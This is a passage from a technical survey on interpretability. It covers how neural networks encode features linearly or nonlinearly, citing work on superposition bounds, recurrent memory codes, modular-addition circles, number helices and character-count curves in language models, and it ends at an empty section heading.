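Going from a million features to a billion raises the number of dimensions required by half or less. Doubling the number of active features doubles one requirement and quadruples the other. Garg and colleagues state their result for nonlinear decoders without a constant, so only its growth can be compared. With a million features, going from ten active features to twenty multiplies k log(M/k) by about 1.9.

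The first row uses the numbers from the copying task, where the guarantees are useless because 270 dimensions would be enough to give every combination of token and position a perpendicular direction. Networks without feedback needed far fewer, since a linear probe could read most of their sequences at width 64. Garg and colleagues' lower bound for recovering values doesn't apply either. It requires an error ε greater than √5 × k^1.5/√M, which is about 3.7 here, and an error that large is meaningless for features between −1 and 1. Their bound for yes-or-no features does allow these values of k and M, but its constant isn't stated. The theorems therefore describe how requirements grow in large systems, but they can't be used to predict the width at which a small GRU should change its code.

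These theorems allow a linear map to read a million independent features from a few thousand dimensions, while the limit on linear superposition rules it out, because the two measure error differently. A feature that is present once in 10,000 inputs has a variance of only 0.0001. A readout that is typically off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, a hundred times the variance, so it fails by Prieto and colleagues' definition. But a threshold at 0.5 would still classify the feature correctly almost every time.

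### Features that a network has to remember

A recurrent network has to store both which feature occurred and when. In the delay task that Sharma and colleagues studied, 30 symbols and a delay of eight steps would make 270 pairs of feature and age, as many as the combinations of token and position in the copying task. They use the term temporal superposition for features of different ages sharing dimensions.

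If the recurrence is linear, the network multiplies the whole hidden state by the same matrix W at every step. A feature that enters along the direction w points along Ww one step later, W²w after two steps, and so on. To study this, Sharma and colleagues mostly used networks of width 2 with a single input feature. The linear ones learned a matrix that rotates and shrinks the state, so an input spirals in towards zero over later steps. The "spiral" formula that fitted the phoneme LSTM describes the same kind of path, although in a copying network the earliest token is the largest.

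The following example, which is not from the paper, uses a delay of one step. An input of strength 1 enters as (2, 0), the recurrence rotates the state by 90 degrees and halves it, and the network outputs the state's second entry. The last column shows what happens if the network also applies a ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, before each rotation.

| Steps since the input | State, linear recurrence | Output | State, ReLU recurrence |
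|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | (−0.5, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −0.25) | −0.25 | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0.125, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0.06) | 0.06 | (0, 0) |

In the linear version, the input produces its output at the right time, but traces of it disturb the output at steps 3 and 5. In the ReLU version, the input disappears after step 2, because by then its only nonzero entry is negative and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The nonlinear networks in the study could suppress old states in this way.

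But the ReLU acts on the whole state, so this works only if inputs are rare. If a second input arrives at step 2, the first entry becomes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. This is positive, so the ReLU erases nothing, and the second input later produces an output of 0.75 instead of 1.

A nonlinear readout helps in a similar way even if the recurrence is linear. If the network replaces negative outputs with zero, a stored feature can't disturb the output as long as it points away from the readout direction. Half of all directions do, so features not yet needed for the output can be packed together in that half. Sharma and colleagues found that networks use this half when inputs are rare. When inputs are frequent, the networks behave almost linearly, and the change between the two regimes is abrupt.

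These results describe the best solutions rather than the ones training usually finds. Shi and colleagues report that 8 to 54 per cent of the trained networks, depending on the experiment, had the geometry they analyse.

### What the theory predicts about width

One prediction is that nonlinear decoding becomes more useful as the number of features a network has to store grows relative to its width. If so, it can be as useful in a large network as in a small one when both store the same number of features per dimension.

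The theorems do not settle which ratio of active features, k, to width, N, measures crowding. Suppose a language model of width 4,096 has 100 features active at once, an invented figure, and a GRU of width 64 stores nine tokens. If a network must read every combination correctly, the required width grows with k², and k²/N is 2.4 for the language model and 1.3 for the GRU, so the language model is more crowded. If it only has to read most combinations correctly, the relevant ratio is closer to k/N, which is 0.02 for the language model and 0.14 for the GRU, so the GRU is more crowded. Neither calculation makes a width of 64 special.

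The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on 12 correlated features are an exception to this prediction. When features are correlated strongly enough, a very narrow network performs best if it keeps only the main patterns of variation, which it can read linearly. The network in the copying task could not do this because the tokens were independent and it needed all of them.

The other prediction is that interference among many active features should favour linear codes. Vompa points out that a small error in a linear code causes a proportionally small error in the answer, while a small error in a discontinuous code can change the answer completely. A network that stores many features in overlapping directions makes small errors all the time.

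For example, suppose a hidden state of width 1,000 contains ten other active features in random directions. They disturb the readout along any one direction by about √(10/1,000) = 0.1. A feature stored at strength 1 is still read correctly, because it takes an error of 0.5 to misread it. In an onion code with a decay of 0.4, an error of 0.2 is enough to misread the second feature and an error of 0.08 is enough to misread the third, so the third would often be wrong. With 100 other active features, the disturbance rises to about 0.32, and the second would often be wrong too.

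This would explain why a magnitude code could work in the copying networks and still be rare elsewhere. Their hidden states held little besides the tokens, and feedback let them subtract each token accurately before reading the next. A language model's hidden states hold much more. The recurrent networks in Sharma and colleagues' study, which became effectively linear when inputs were frequent, also fit the argument. But none of the theorems above proves that interference leads to a linear code, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

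The two predictions are compatible, because the first is about decoding and the second is about encoding. A network could add its features together as directions, which tolerates interference, and then read them with several nonlinear steps, which needs less width. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle decode step by step in this way. Steering vectors would work on such a network, but linear probes and sparse autoencoders would miss some of what it stores.

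### Where the assumptions fail

A mathematician using the theorems can choose the directions, but a trained network has to find them by gradient descent. Well-spaced directions also don't guarantee that the features can be decoded. For example, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another are as far apart as possible, but they add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish all three features being present from none being present.

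The guarantees also treat the features as unrelated. Garg and colleagues' guarantee covers every combination of up to k features, including many that never occur in real data. Vompa's guarantee requires the features' directions to be independent of which features occur together. Training tends to break that condition, as the overlap between December and Christmas shows. Correlation can then make interference more helpful than the theory predicts on familiar inputs, and more harmful on unusual ones such as "Christmas in July".

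Real networks also have to compute with the features they store, which can take more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that take yes-or-no features as input and compute whether both features in each chosen pair are present. If a network has width N and a fixed number of layers, and must be able to handle any list of pairs, it can compute the answers for at most about N²/log N pairs. A single layer of the same width could store exponentially many such answers. A network may therefore reach its limit on computing features well before its limit on storing them.

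Finally, all of these capacity results assume a linear encoding. They compare ways of reading features from a sum of directions, but don't show what a network could gain by combining its features in some other way. Garg and colleagues leave that question open.

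## Nonlinear encodings in other small networks

Researchers had already described recurrent networks in the 1990s that, like the copying networks, store information by size. But several small networks that look strongly nonlinear, with states on circles or fractals, use codes that a linear map can read.

### Counters and stacks

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A Recurrent Neural Network that Learns to Count*, trained recurrent networks with two hidden units to predict each next symbol in strings such as "aaabbb", where a run of a's comes before an equally long run of b's. The network can't predict when the first "b" will come, but if it has counted the a's, it can predict everything after that, including where the string ends.

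The successful networks kept the count as a distance. Each "a" moved the state closer to a fixed point, where the state would stop changing, and each "b" moved it away from another fixed point at a matching rate. In a simplified version with one number, each "a" halves the number and each "b" doubles it. Starting from 1, the string "aaabbb" gives

0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1

and the string is over when the number returns to 1.

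This makes the encoding nonlinear, because the second "a" changes the number by 0.25 and the third by only 0.125. A linear map can't return the count as a number, but it can still classify it, because the counts lie in order along a line and choosing the highest of several linear scores can divide a line into several intervals. In the toy onion code, by contrast, the values of the second token alternate along the line.

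Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, designed a network by hand that keeps a whole stack in one number. A stack is a list in which only the most recently added item is accessible. They wrote each bit as a digit in base 4, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1, with the top of the stack in the first place after the point. If t is the stored number and b is a bit, the network works as follows:

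- To add b, it replaces t with t/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To read the top bit, it computes 4t − 2 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1.
- To remove the top bit b, it replaces t with 4t − (2b + 1).

Adding a 0 to an empty stack sets its value, t, to 0.25, and adding a 1 on top sets t to 0.8125. To read the top bit, the network computes 1.25 and cuts it off at 1. Removing that bit returns t to 0.25. For the next reading, the network computes −1 and raises it to 0. Since the digits 0 and 2 never occur in a stored item, t is below 0.5 if the top bit is 0 and at least 0.75 if it is 1.

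Two such stacks can replace the tape of a Turing machine, so a network of fixed size could carry out any computation if its numbers had unlimited precision. Computers store numbers with limited precision, though, and each item on the stack contributes only a quarter as much to the stored number as the one above it, so items deep enough in the stack are lost to rounding.

Like the onion code, the stack code has a linear encoding and a nonlinear decoding, but the two codes differ in which item is largest. A stack returns the newest item first, so the network shrinks everything already stored whenever it adds an item. A copying network has to return the oldest token first, so it shrinks each new token instead.

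Neither of the two older studies shows what happens as networks get wider. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed networks with two hidden units, and Siegelmann and Sontag's network was not trained.

### Two ways to add on a circle

A second group of small networks is nonlinear in a different sense. These networks learn modular addition, which wraps round as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that a small transformer learned to do this by placing the numbers around circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then showed that similar networks can use the same circles in two different ways.

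Their networks added numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round after 58. On each circle, the number a has the position (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, using the identity

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. The difficult step is multiplying the two inputs together. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, because attention multiplies the content of one token by weights that depend on others.

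The "pizza" algorithm needs no multiplication. It averages the positions of the two numbers and finds the answer from the midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, with the number n at an angle of 30n degrees, the pairs 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both have midpoints at 90 degrees, at distances of 0.87 and 0.5 from the centre. The pair 7 + 11, which also gives 6 on the clock, has its midpoint at 270 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that give 6 lie on one line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line.

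The network then has to treat the two ends of a line as the same answer, which it can do by doubling the angle. Doubling 90 and 270 degrees gives 180 and 540 degrees, which both point to 6 on the clock. For a midpoint (x, y), the quantity |x| − |y| is approximately the distance from the centre times the cosine of the doubled angle, and a ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values.

The pizza algorithm works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 0 + 6 and 1 + 7 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite, the midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4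 per cent, while a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

The circles themselves break only the requirement that each feature needs a single dimension, as circles of weekdays do in language models. The sum is harder to read. A short proof, which is not in the paper, shows that no linear map can read it from the averaged positions, however many circles the network uses:

1. Take all the ordered pairs that add up to 6. Each number occurs exactly once as the first of the pair and once as the second.
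2. The same is true of the pairs that add up to 7, so the average state is identical for the two answers.
3. A linear map's average score for "6" is therefore the same over both sets of pairs, and so is its average score for "7".
4. To be right every time, the map would have to score "6" higher on average over the first set and "7" higher over the second, which is impossible.

The proof applies to any state, of any width, that is a sum of one vector for each number. A network that stores the two numbers linearly therefore needs a nonlinear step to add them, whether it has 32 dimensions or 3,000. The nonlinear step it learns can change with width.

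### How width and attention choose the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512. They also varied an "attention rate" from 0 to 1, which sets how much the network uses its own attention weights rather than constant ones. At a rate of 1 the network is an ordinary transformer, and at 0 its attention doesn't depend on what the tokens are.

They told the algorithms apart partly by checking whether the score for the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers. The score should depend on it in a pizza network, because the midpoint of two distant numbers is close to the centre. Their measure runs from 0, if only the difference matters, to 1, if the difference is irrelevant. One typical network without attention scored 0.17, and one with attention scored 0.85.

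At width 128, networks with a low attention rate learned the pizza algorithm and those with a high rate learned the clock. When width also varied, the boundary between the algorithms was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock. At a given attention rate near the boundary, a narrow network would therefore tend to use the clock and a wide one the pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number as the network widens. They did not test this explanation separately.

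This is a second case in which size changes the solution, but it differs from the copying experiment. Every run in the comparison used circles to store the numbers, so width changed how the networks combined the numbers rather than how they stored each one. The narrow networks also had no apparent difficulty fitting the task, since every run reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out sums.

The comparison leaves out most of the runs. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. It is therefore unclear how width affects which of the available solutions a network learns.

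### A fractal that a linear map can read

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a network can store a shape much more complicated than a circle in a linearly readable form. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from processes with hidden states. A good predictor has to keep track of its belief state, which is the list of probabilities of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

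In one of their examples, the process repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. Before observing any bits, a predictor should give each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. The first bit it observes is the fixed 1 with probability 1/3, and a random bit that comes out as 1 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the predictor observes a 1, the fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, so it should give probability 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the cycle restarting with a 0.

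Each update divides by the total probability of the token just seen, so tokens don't make fixed contributions that add up to the belief state. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, repeated updates scatter the possible beliefs in a fractal pattern inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues took 64-dimensional activations from the final layer of a trained transformer and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from them to the correct beliefs. The map's output closely reproduced the fractal.

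Two controls make it unlikely that the pattern is an artifact of fitting the map. When the researchers fitted the map to only 20 per cent of the inputs, it still worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every hidden state to the middle of the triangle.

The fractal can therefore still be decoded linearly. It needs two dimensions because the three probabilities add up to 1, which leaves two free to vary. As with the Othello board, whether the encoding is linear depends on the choice of feature, since the state is a nonlinear function of the tokens but a linear function of the beliefs. The study did not include interventions, so it doesn't show that the network uses this linear form to make its predictions.

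A second process produced two random bits and then a third bit that was 1 if the first two differed. A linear map could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, but it could from all the layers joined. This result is weaker than the first because the process has only 36 belief states. A linear map with a constant can move 36 points in 35 or more dimensions to almost any arrangement, so success mainly shows that the joined layers distinguish the beliefs consistently. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

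Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, so the task does not require this linear form. Gradient descent seems to tend toward the linear solution, at least at the one width they describe. They expect that a network needs about as many dimensions as the process has hidden states to predict as well as possible, and that one with fewer would have to compress its beliefs. They did not train the same transformer at smaller widths, which would test whether the compressed form is still linear.

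### When the task changes but the network does not

If training usually finds a linear form, what decides where in the network it appears? Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained five architectures on the same three tasks: a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and two state space models, Mamba and Mamba-2. Each had four layers and a width of 128, and Jiang trained each one four times per task.

In the parity task, the network outputs after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are currently open. Jiang trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the correct answer. The table gives the average scores at the first and third layers, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

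| Architecture | Parity, first layer | Parity, third layer | Permutations, first layer | Permutations, third layer | Brackets, first layer | Brackets, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mamba | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
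| GRU | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

By the fourth layer, every score was above 0.9. In the same architecture, the answer can therefore become readable almost at once on one task and only at the end on another. Results also varied between runs, which the averages don't show. In one of the four GRUs, a probe could read parity perfectly from the first layer, while probes on the other three scored about 0.2.

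A linear probe's low score in an early layer doesn't prove that the network encodes the answer nonlinearly there, because the network may not have computed the answer yet. The clearest sign of a nonlinear code was in Mamba's first layer on the bracket task, where a nonlinear probe was about 6 percentage points more accurate than a linear one. The difference was less than 1 point at the layers where the answer became readable.

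Jiang points out that the number of open brackets is the number opened minus the number closed, so a linear map can calculate it from any layer that counts both. A linear map can't calculate parity from a count of 1s in the same way, because parity flips with every additional 1. Jiang also tried to predict more broadly which tasks become readable early, but the predictions failed on all three new tasks. For example, Jiang expected the carried digit in base-4 addition to become readable late, but it was readable early in both architectures tested. Jiang presents the change between tasks as the paper's motivation rather than one of its main results.

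A more controlled experiment kept the inputs the same and changed only what the networks had to predict. Some were trained to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and others the number of open brackets. Jiang probed both groups for the bracket type at positions where simple token counts did not help, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent. At the third layer, the probe was 96 per cent accurate on transformers trained to predict the type and 54 per cent on those trained to predict the number. For Mamba, the figures were 80 and 50 per cent. A nonlinear probe recovered nothing more from the networks trained to predict the number, so they probably discarded the bracket type rather than encoding it nonlinearly.

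This difference did not reappear in pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters once Jiang compared models that were equally accurate at their own tasks. Those models were much wider, but they had also learned from ordinary text first, so we can't attribute the result to width.

The main experiments in *Refit the Probe* test how many directions hold a feature, which is a different aspect of the three senses. Parity is a single bit and needs only one direction. Yet after Jiang deleted the direction that a probe used for parity in Mamba, a new probe was 98.8 per cent accurate, compared with 98.7 per cent before. In Mamba-2, Jiang had to remove an average of 66 of the 128 directions before a linear probe fell to chance. A network with spare width can therefore keep a one-dimensional feature in many overlapping forms, which makes the feature easier to find but harder to remove.

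### Two memories on a curved surface

The closest of these later studies to the copying task uses continuous values instead of symbols. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (December 2025), Pellegrino and Chadwick trained recurrent networks with 100 units to remember two angles and output them in the same order after a delay.

Each angle ranges over a full circle, so the pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that the hidden states of any network that does the task correctly must lie on a torus that doesn't cross itself, because a crossing would give two different pairs the same state.

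A strict onion code would fail this test in two dimensions. If the network represents the first angle as an arrow of length 1 and the second as an arrow of length 0.4, then adds them, the pairs (24°, 270°) and (336°, 90°) both end at about (0.92, 0), and no decoder could tell them apart. The copying networks could use shared directions because they had only 30 separate symbols, which left gaps between their vectors. Continuous angles leave no gaps. A code that works for one kind of data can therefore fail for another at the same width.

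Pellegrino and Chadwick found that the torus had positive curvature in some places and negative curvature in others. If the networks had encoded each angle as an ordinary circle in its own plane, with the two planes perpendicular, the torus would have had no intrinsic curvature, like a sheet of paper rolled into a tube. The result rules out that arrangement but not linear encoding in general, because vectors from overlapping planes can also add up to a curved surface. The study didn't test whether each angle's contribution stays the same when the other angle changes, so it doesn't establish whether the encoding is linear.

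The surface stayed stable during the delay, but during recall it stretched along the angle due for output and shrank along the other. This resembles the onion code, in which the next token to output is the largest, except that these networks adjusted the sizes during recall as well as storage.

In a separate decision task, a cue indicated which of two noisy inputs the network should judge, and the network gradually compressed the irrelevant one. Pellegrino and Chadwick tested whether this compression mattered by penalising any difference in how strongly the state responded to the two inputs. With the penalty, the average error rose from 0.001 to 0.239. The error returned to 0.001 when they trained the recurrent weights only to compress the irrelevant input and then trained the rest of the network on the task.

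The experiment is good evidence that compression helps, although the errors under the penalty varied widely (standard deviation 0.257). But a linear encoding could also compress an input, by multiplying its contribution by a smaller number. Stronger evidence of nonlinearity is that the same change in the relevant input changed the state more when that input was close to the boundary between the two decisions. All these networks had 100 units, and the study includes no comparison with wider ones.

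### Whether size, task or architecture matters most

In a rough comparison, differences between tasks account for about 92 per cent of the variance across the fifteen first-layer averages in Jiang's table, and differences between architectures account for about 5 per cent. The comparison covers only how early an answer becomes linearly readable, and a different choice of tasks could change the split. Width was fixed, so its share of the variance is unknown.

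Within this group, researchers varied width systematically only in the modular addition networks, where its effect depended on the attention rate. In the copying experiment, the effect of width depended on feedback. Prieto and colleagues' networks for 12 correlated features also changed their code with width, but the narrowest used the linear code. Width can clearly matter, but its effect has no consistent direction across these tasks.

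The task seems to explain more of the variation than width or architecture, if "task" covers the kind of data as well as what the network has to output and in what order. The task determines whether a network needs to keep every item, whether it can remove one before reading the next, and whether values can share a direction without being confused with each other. This ranking is tentative because no study has varied all three factors together. A direct test would train GRUs, LSTMs and transformers at several widths to copy a sequence, reverse it, or recall a single requested token, and apply the same probes and interventions to each network.

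## Evidence from large language models

The language models that researchers usually study have hidden states of between 512 and several thousand numbers, much wider than those of the copying networks that used a magnitude code. If narrowness causes nonlinear codes, these models should contain few of them, and a given feature should become more linear as models get wider. Researchers have found several curved features in large models, including circles, a helix and a more complicated twisting curve, but all lie in small linear subspaces. It is much less clear whether features become more linear as models get larger.

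### Weekdays and months on circles

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months in circles, without choosing in advance which features to look for. They started with sparse autoencoders trained on the models' hidden states. A sparse autoencoder tends to learn many vectors spread around a circle and to use only one or two at a time, because training penalises nonzero scores. A few fixed vectors could also describe the circle, but several of them would need nonzero scores for almost every day.

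Neighbouring vectors on the circle point in similar directions. The researchers grouped the dictionary vectors by similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the result.

They also tested whether each shape could be split into simpler features. Real data never fit the definition of an irreducible feature exactly, so they measured how closely each group fitted it:

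- To test for independent parts, they rotated a pair of axes and recorded the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gave about the other. On a circle this never falls to zero, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.
- To test for parts that never occur together, they looked for a narrow band around a straight line that contained as many points as possible. If two one-dimensional features take turns in the same plane, one band can hold every point at which only the first is present.

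Engels and colleagues measured at least 0.95 bits of shared information at every angle for weekdays in GPT-2, and the fullest band held 47.5 per cent of the points. On a score that combined the two tests, weekdays ranked 9th out of 1,000 groups, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. They had already picked out these three groups by eye. They don't know why they found so few other groups with a recognisable meaning. There may be few such features, or most may need more than two dimensions.

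To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

The researchers then edited the hidden state at the word for the day. They moved the day's point on the circle to the position of another day and replaced everything else in the state with its average over all the prompts, so the edited state contained no information about the day except its place on the circle. In early layers, this edit was almost as effective as copying in the whole hidden state from a prompt about the other day.

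Another of their experiments directly tested for a magnitude code. In layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they placed the point at 100 different angles and at distances from zero to twice the normal radius. The results indicated that the angle encodes the day. If the model had stored the day as a magnitude, moving the point outwards would have changed it. In GPT-2, the distance from the centre seems to reflect the feature's strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

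The plane that the sparse autoencoder found in Mistral's layer 8 without using labels worked nearly as well for editing as a circle fitted to labelled days. The plane also worked in layer 6, where the circle fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect. These results suggest that the circle is not just a product of the fitting. The positions between the days are also meaningful, since "very late on Monday" falls on the side of Monday nearer to Tuesday.

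### Numbers on a helix

Large language models represent numbers in a more complicated shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models added two numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent respectively.

For each number, the researchers modelled the hidden state as a weighted sum of nine quantities. One is the number itself, and the other eight are its coordinates on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. As the number increases, the state moves along a straight axis while going around the four circles at different speeds. They call this shape a generalised helix.

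On the circle with period 10, for example, 37 is at 252 degrees, as are 7, 17 and 47. On the circle with period 100, 37 is at 133 degrees and 47 is at 169. The first circle therefore gives the last digit, and the second gives the approximate size.

A linear map can decode the helix. Suppose all four circles have a radius of 1 and we score each possible number as we scored the weekdays earlier. If the helix represents 37, then 37 scores 4, 38 scores 1.1 and 47 scores 3.8. The correct number scores highest, though its margin over 47 is small. In GPT-J the circles with longer periods were larger, which would widen the margin.

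The helix also lies in a small subspace, with at most eight dimensions out of 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The maximum is eight because one of the helix's nine quantities, the second coordinate on the circle with period 2, is zero for every whole number.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong number, then replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the score of the correct answer at the layer where it had the most effect. For comparison, they also inserted the whole hidden state for the right number, its nine main directions of variation, and a polynomial with nine terms.

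| Task | Whole state | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add another number | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| Subtract 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Divide by 5 and round down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Tell odd from even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the whole state, and the polynomial had 37 per cent. Both have nine terms, so the number of terms doesn't explain the difference. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect. But the helix did worse than the nine main directions on division, multiplication and solving for x, so it doesn't capture everything GPT-J stores about numbers.

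In the modular addition networks, no linear map could compute the sum from the two stored numbers. Ordinary addition is easier in principle, because the straight parts of the two helices can be added directly. But GPT-J seems to rely mainly on the circles, which scored 6.83 for addition without the straight part, close to the full helix's 7.21. Its middle layers combine the two helices into a new one for the answer, and later layers turn that helix into a prediction.

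The straight part stores the number as a distance, but it isn't an onion code. It holds only one value, which the model can read without subtracting anything first.

### A character count on a twisting curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens of varying length, not individual characters. To predict a line break, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

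When the researchers averaged the model's hidden states after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe could still predict the count very accurately from the hidden state (R² = 0.985), so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

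A helix shows how both results can be true. If the state for count c is (cos c, sin c, c), a linear probe can read c perfectly from the third entry, even though the points lie on a helix rather than a line. A linear probe's success therefore doesn't show that a feature is one-dimensional.

The model uses this curve. When the researchers removed the subspace the curve occupies, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. In another test, on a line with 42 characters, they replaced the part of the state in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different character count. This changed whether the model ended the line.

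One reason for using a curve is that the model has to compare the character count with the line width. Attention compares vectors by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the count and the width both lay on a single line through zero, a width of 50 would give products of 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500 for counts of 30, 50 and 70, so the result would keep rising after the line was full. If both instead lay on a circle of radius 1, with each character adding 2 degrees, the same comparison would give 0.77, 1 and 0.77, with a peak where the count equals the width.

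Rotating one of the curves moves the peak to slightly before the end of the line, when a warning is useful. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this, each with a different offset. They also found that by the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A linear boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't, even though the character count is represented on a curve.

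The model also builds the curve by adding nearly straight pieces, one from each relevant attention head in the first layer. For example, suppose one head's output grows along a line until the count reaches 50 and then stays constant, while a second head's output starts to grow at 50 in a perpendicular direction. The sum of the two outputs follows the first line up to 50, then turns at a right angle.

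### Looking for a magnitude code

These shapes contradict the claim that every feature needs only one direction. But none is equivalent to the onion code, because each lies in a small subspace and a linear map can recover the value it encodes.

No published study appears to have found an onion code in a large language model. In their survey, Lee and colleagues describe other nonlinear representations in language models, including circles, the number helix, and a spiral for the periodic table in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

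Gurnee and colleagues give a reason transformers might not store a count as a length. If the counts from 1 to 150 were evenly spaced along one direction, the model would need either very large values or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Normalisation makes this worse because it rescales the hidden state to a roughly constant size before a layer reads it, which removes information about its overall length.

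To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the count c is one entry of the state and everything else contributes a perpendicular entry of 10. Normalisation keeps only the direction of (c, 10). Increasing c from 1 to 2 turns this direction by 5.6 degrees, but increasing it from 149 to 150 turns it by only 0.025 degrees, so the model could hardly distinguish the last two counts.

This argument is weaker against an onion code, which depends on the relative sizes of several tokens. In the earlier example, the toy model's state after reading "b a b" was (0.4, 1.16, 0). Normalisation changes it to about (0.33, 0.95, 0), which preserves the order, with "b" still the largest, although the model would have to adjust how much it subtracts.

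Attention is probably a stronger reason. A transformer can access earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to store a whole sequence in one hidden state, as the copying GRUs had to. Language models do receive their own outputs as input, which is one of the conditions under which the onion code appeared, but they mostly don't have the memory problem that the code solved.

The lack of examples is also weak evidence because common methods, including sparse autoencoders, could miss an onion code. Methods that rank directions by size might discard the small contributions that hold the later tokens.

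Xu (2026) found in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that small contributions can be important in real language models. The unembedding is the linear map that turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Xu changed this hidden state along the 5 per cent of directions that the map amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average altered the model's predictions several times as much.

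This can happen because the model's prediction often depends on a small difference between two likely tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a slight change could switch the prediction from "cup" to "glass". Xu found the effect in all ten models tested, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, though a minority of the texts accounted for most of the extra prediction error. The result shows that a search for a magnitude code should measure each component's effect on the output as well as its size. It isn't evidence of such a code, because these differences still lie along directions.

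Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to steer Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences in activations between examples with and without the behaviour pointed in similar directions. Braun suggests that the unreliable cases involve representations that a single direction can't approximate. These could be nonlinear, but a mixture of several linear features would also make steering unreliable.

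### Comparing models of different sizes

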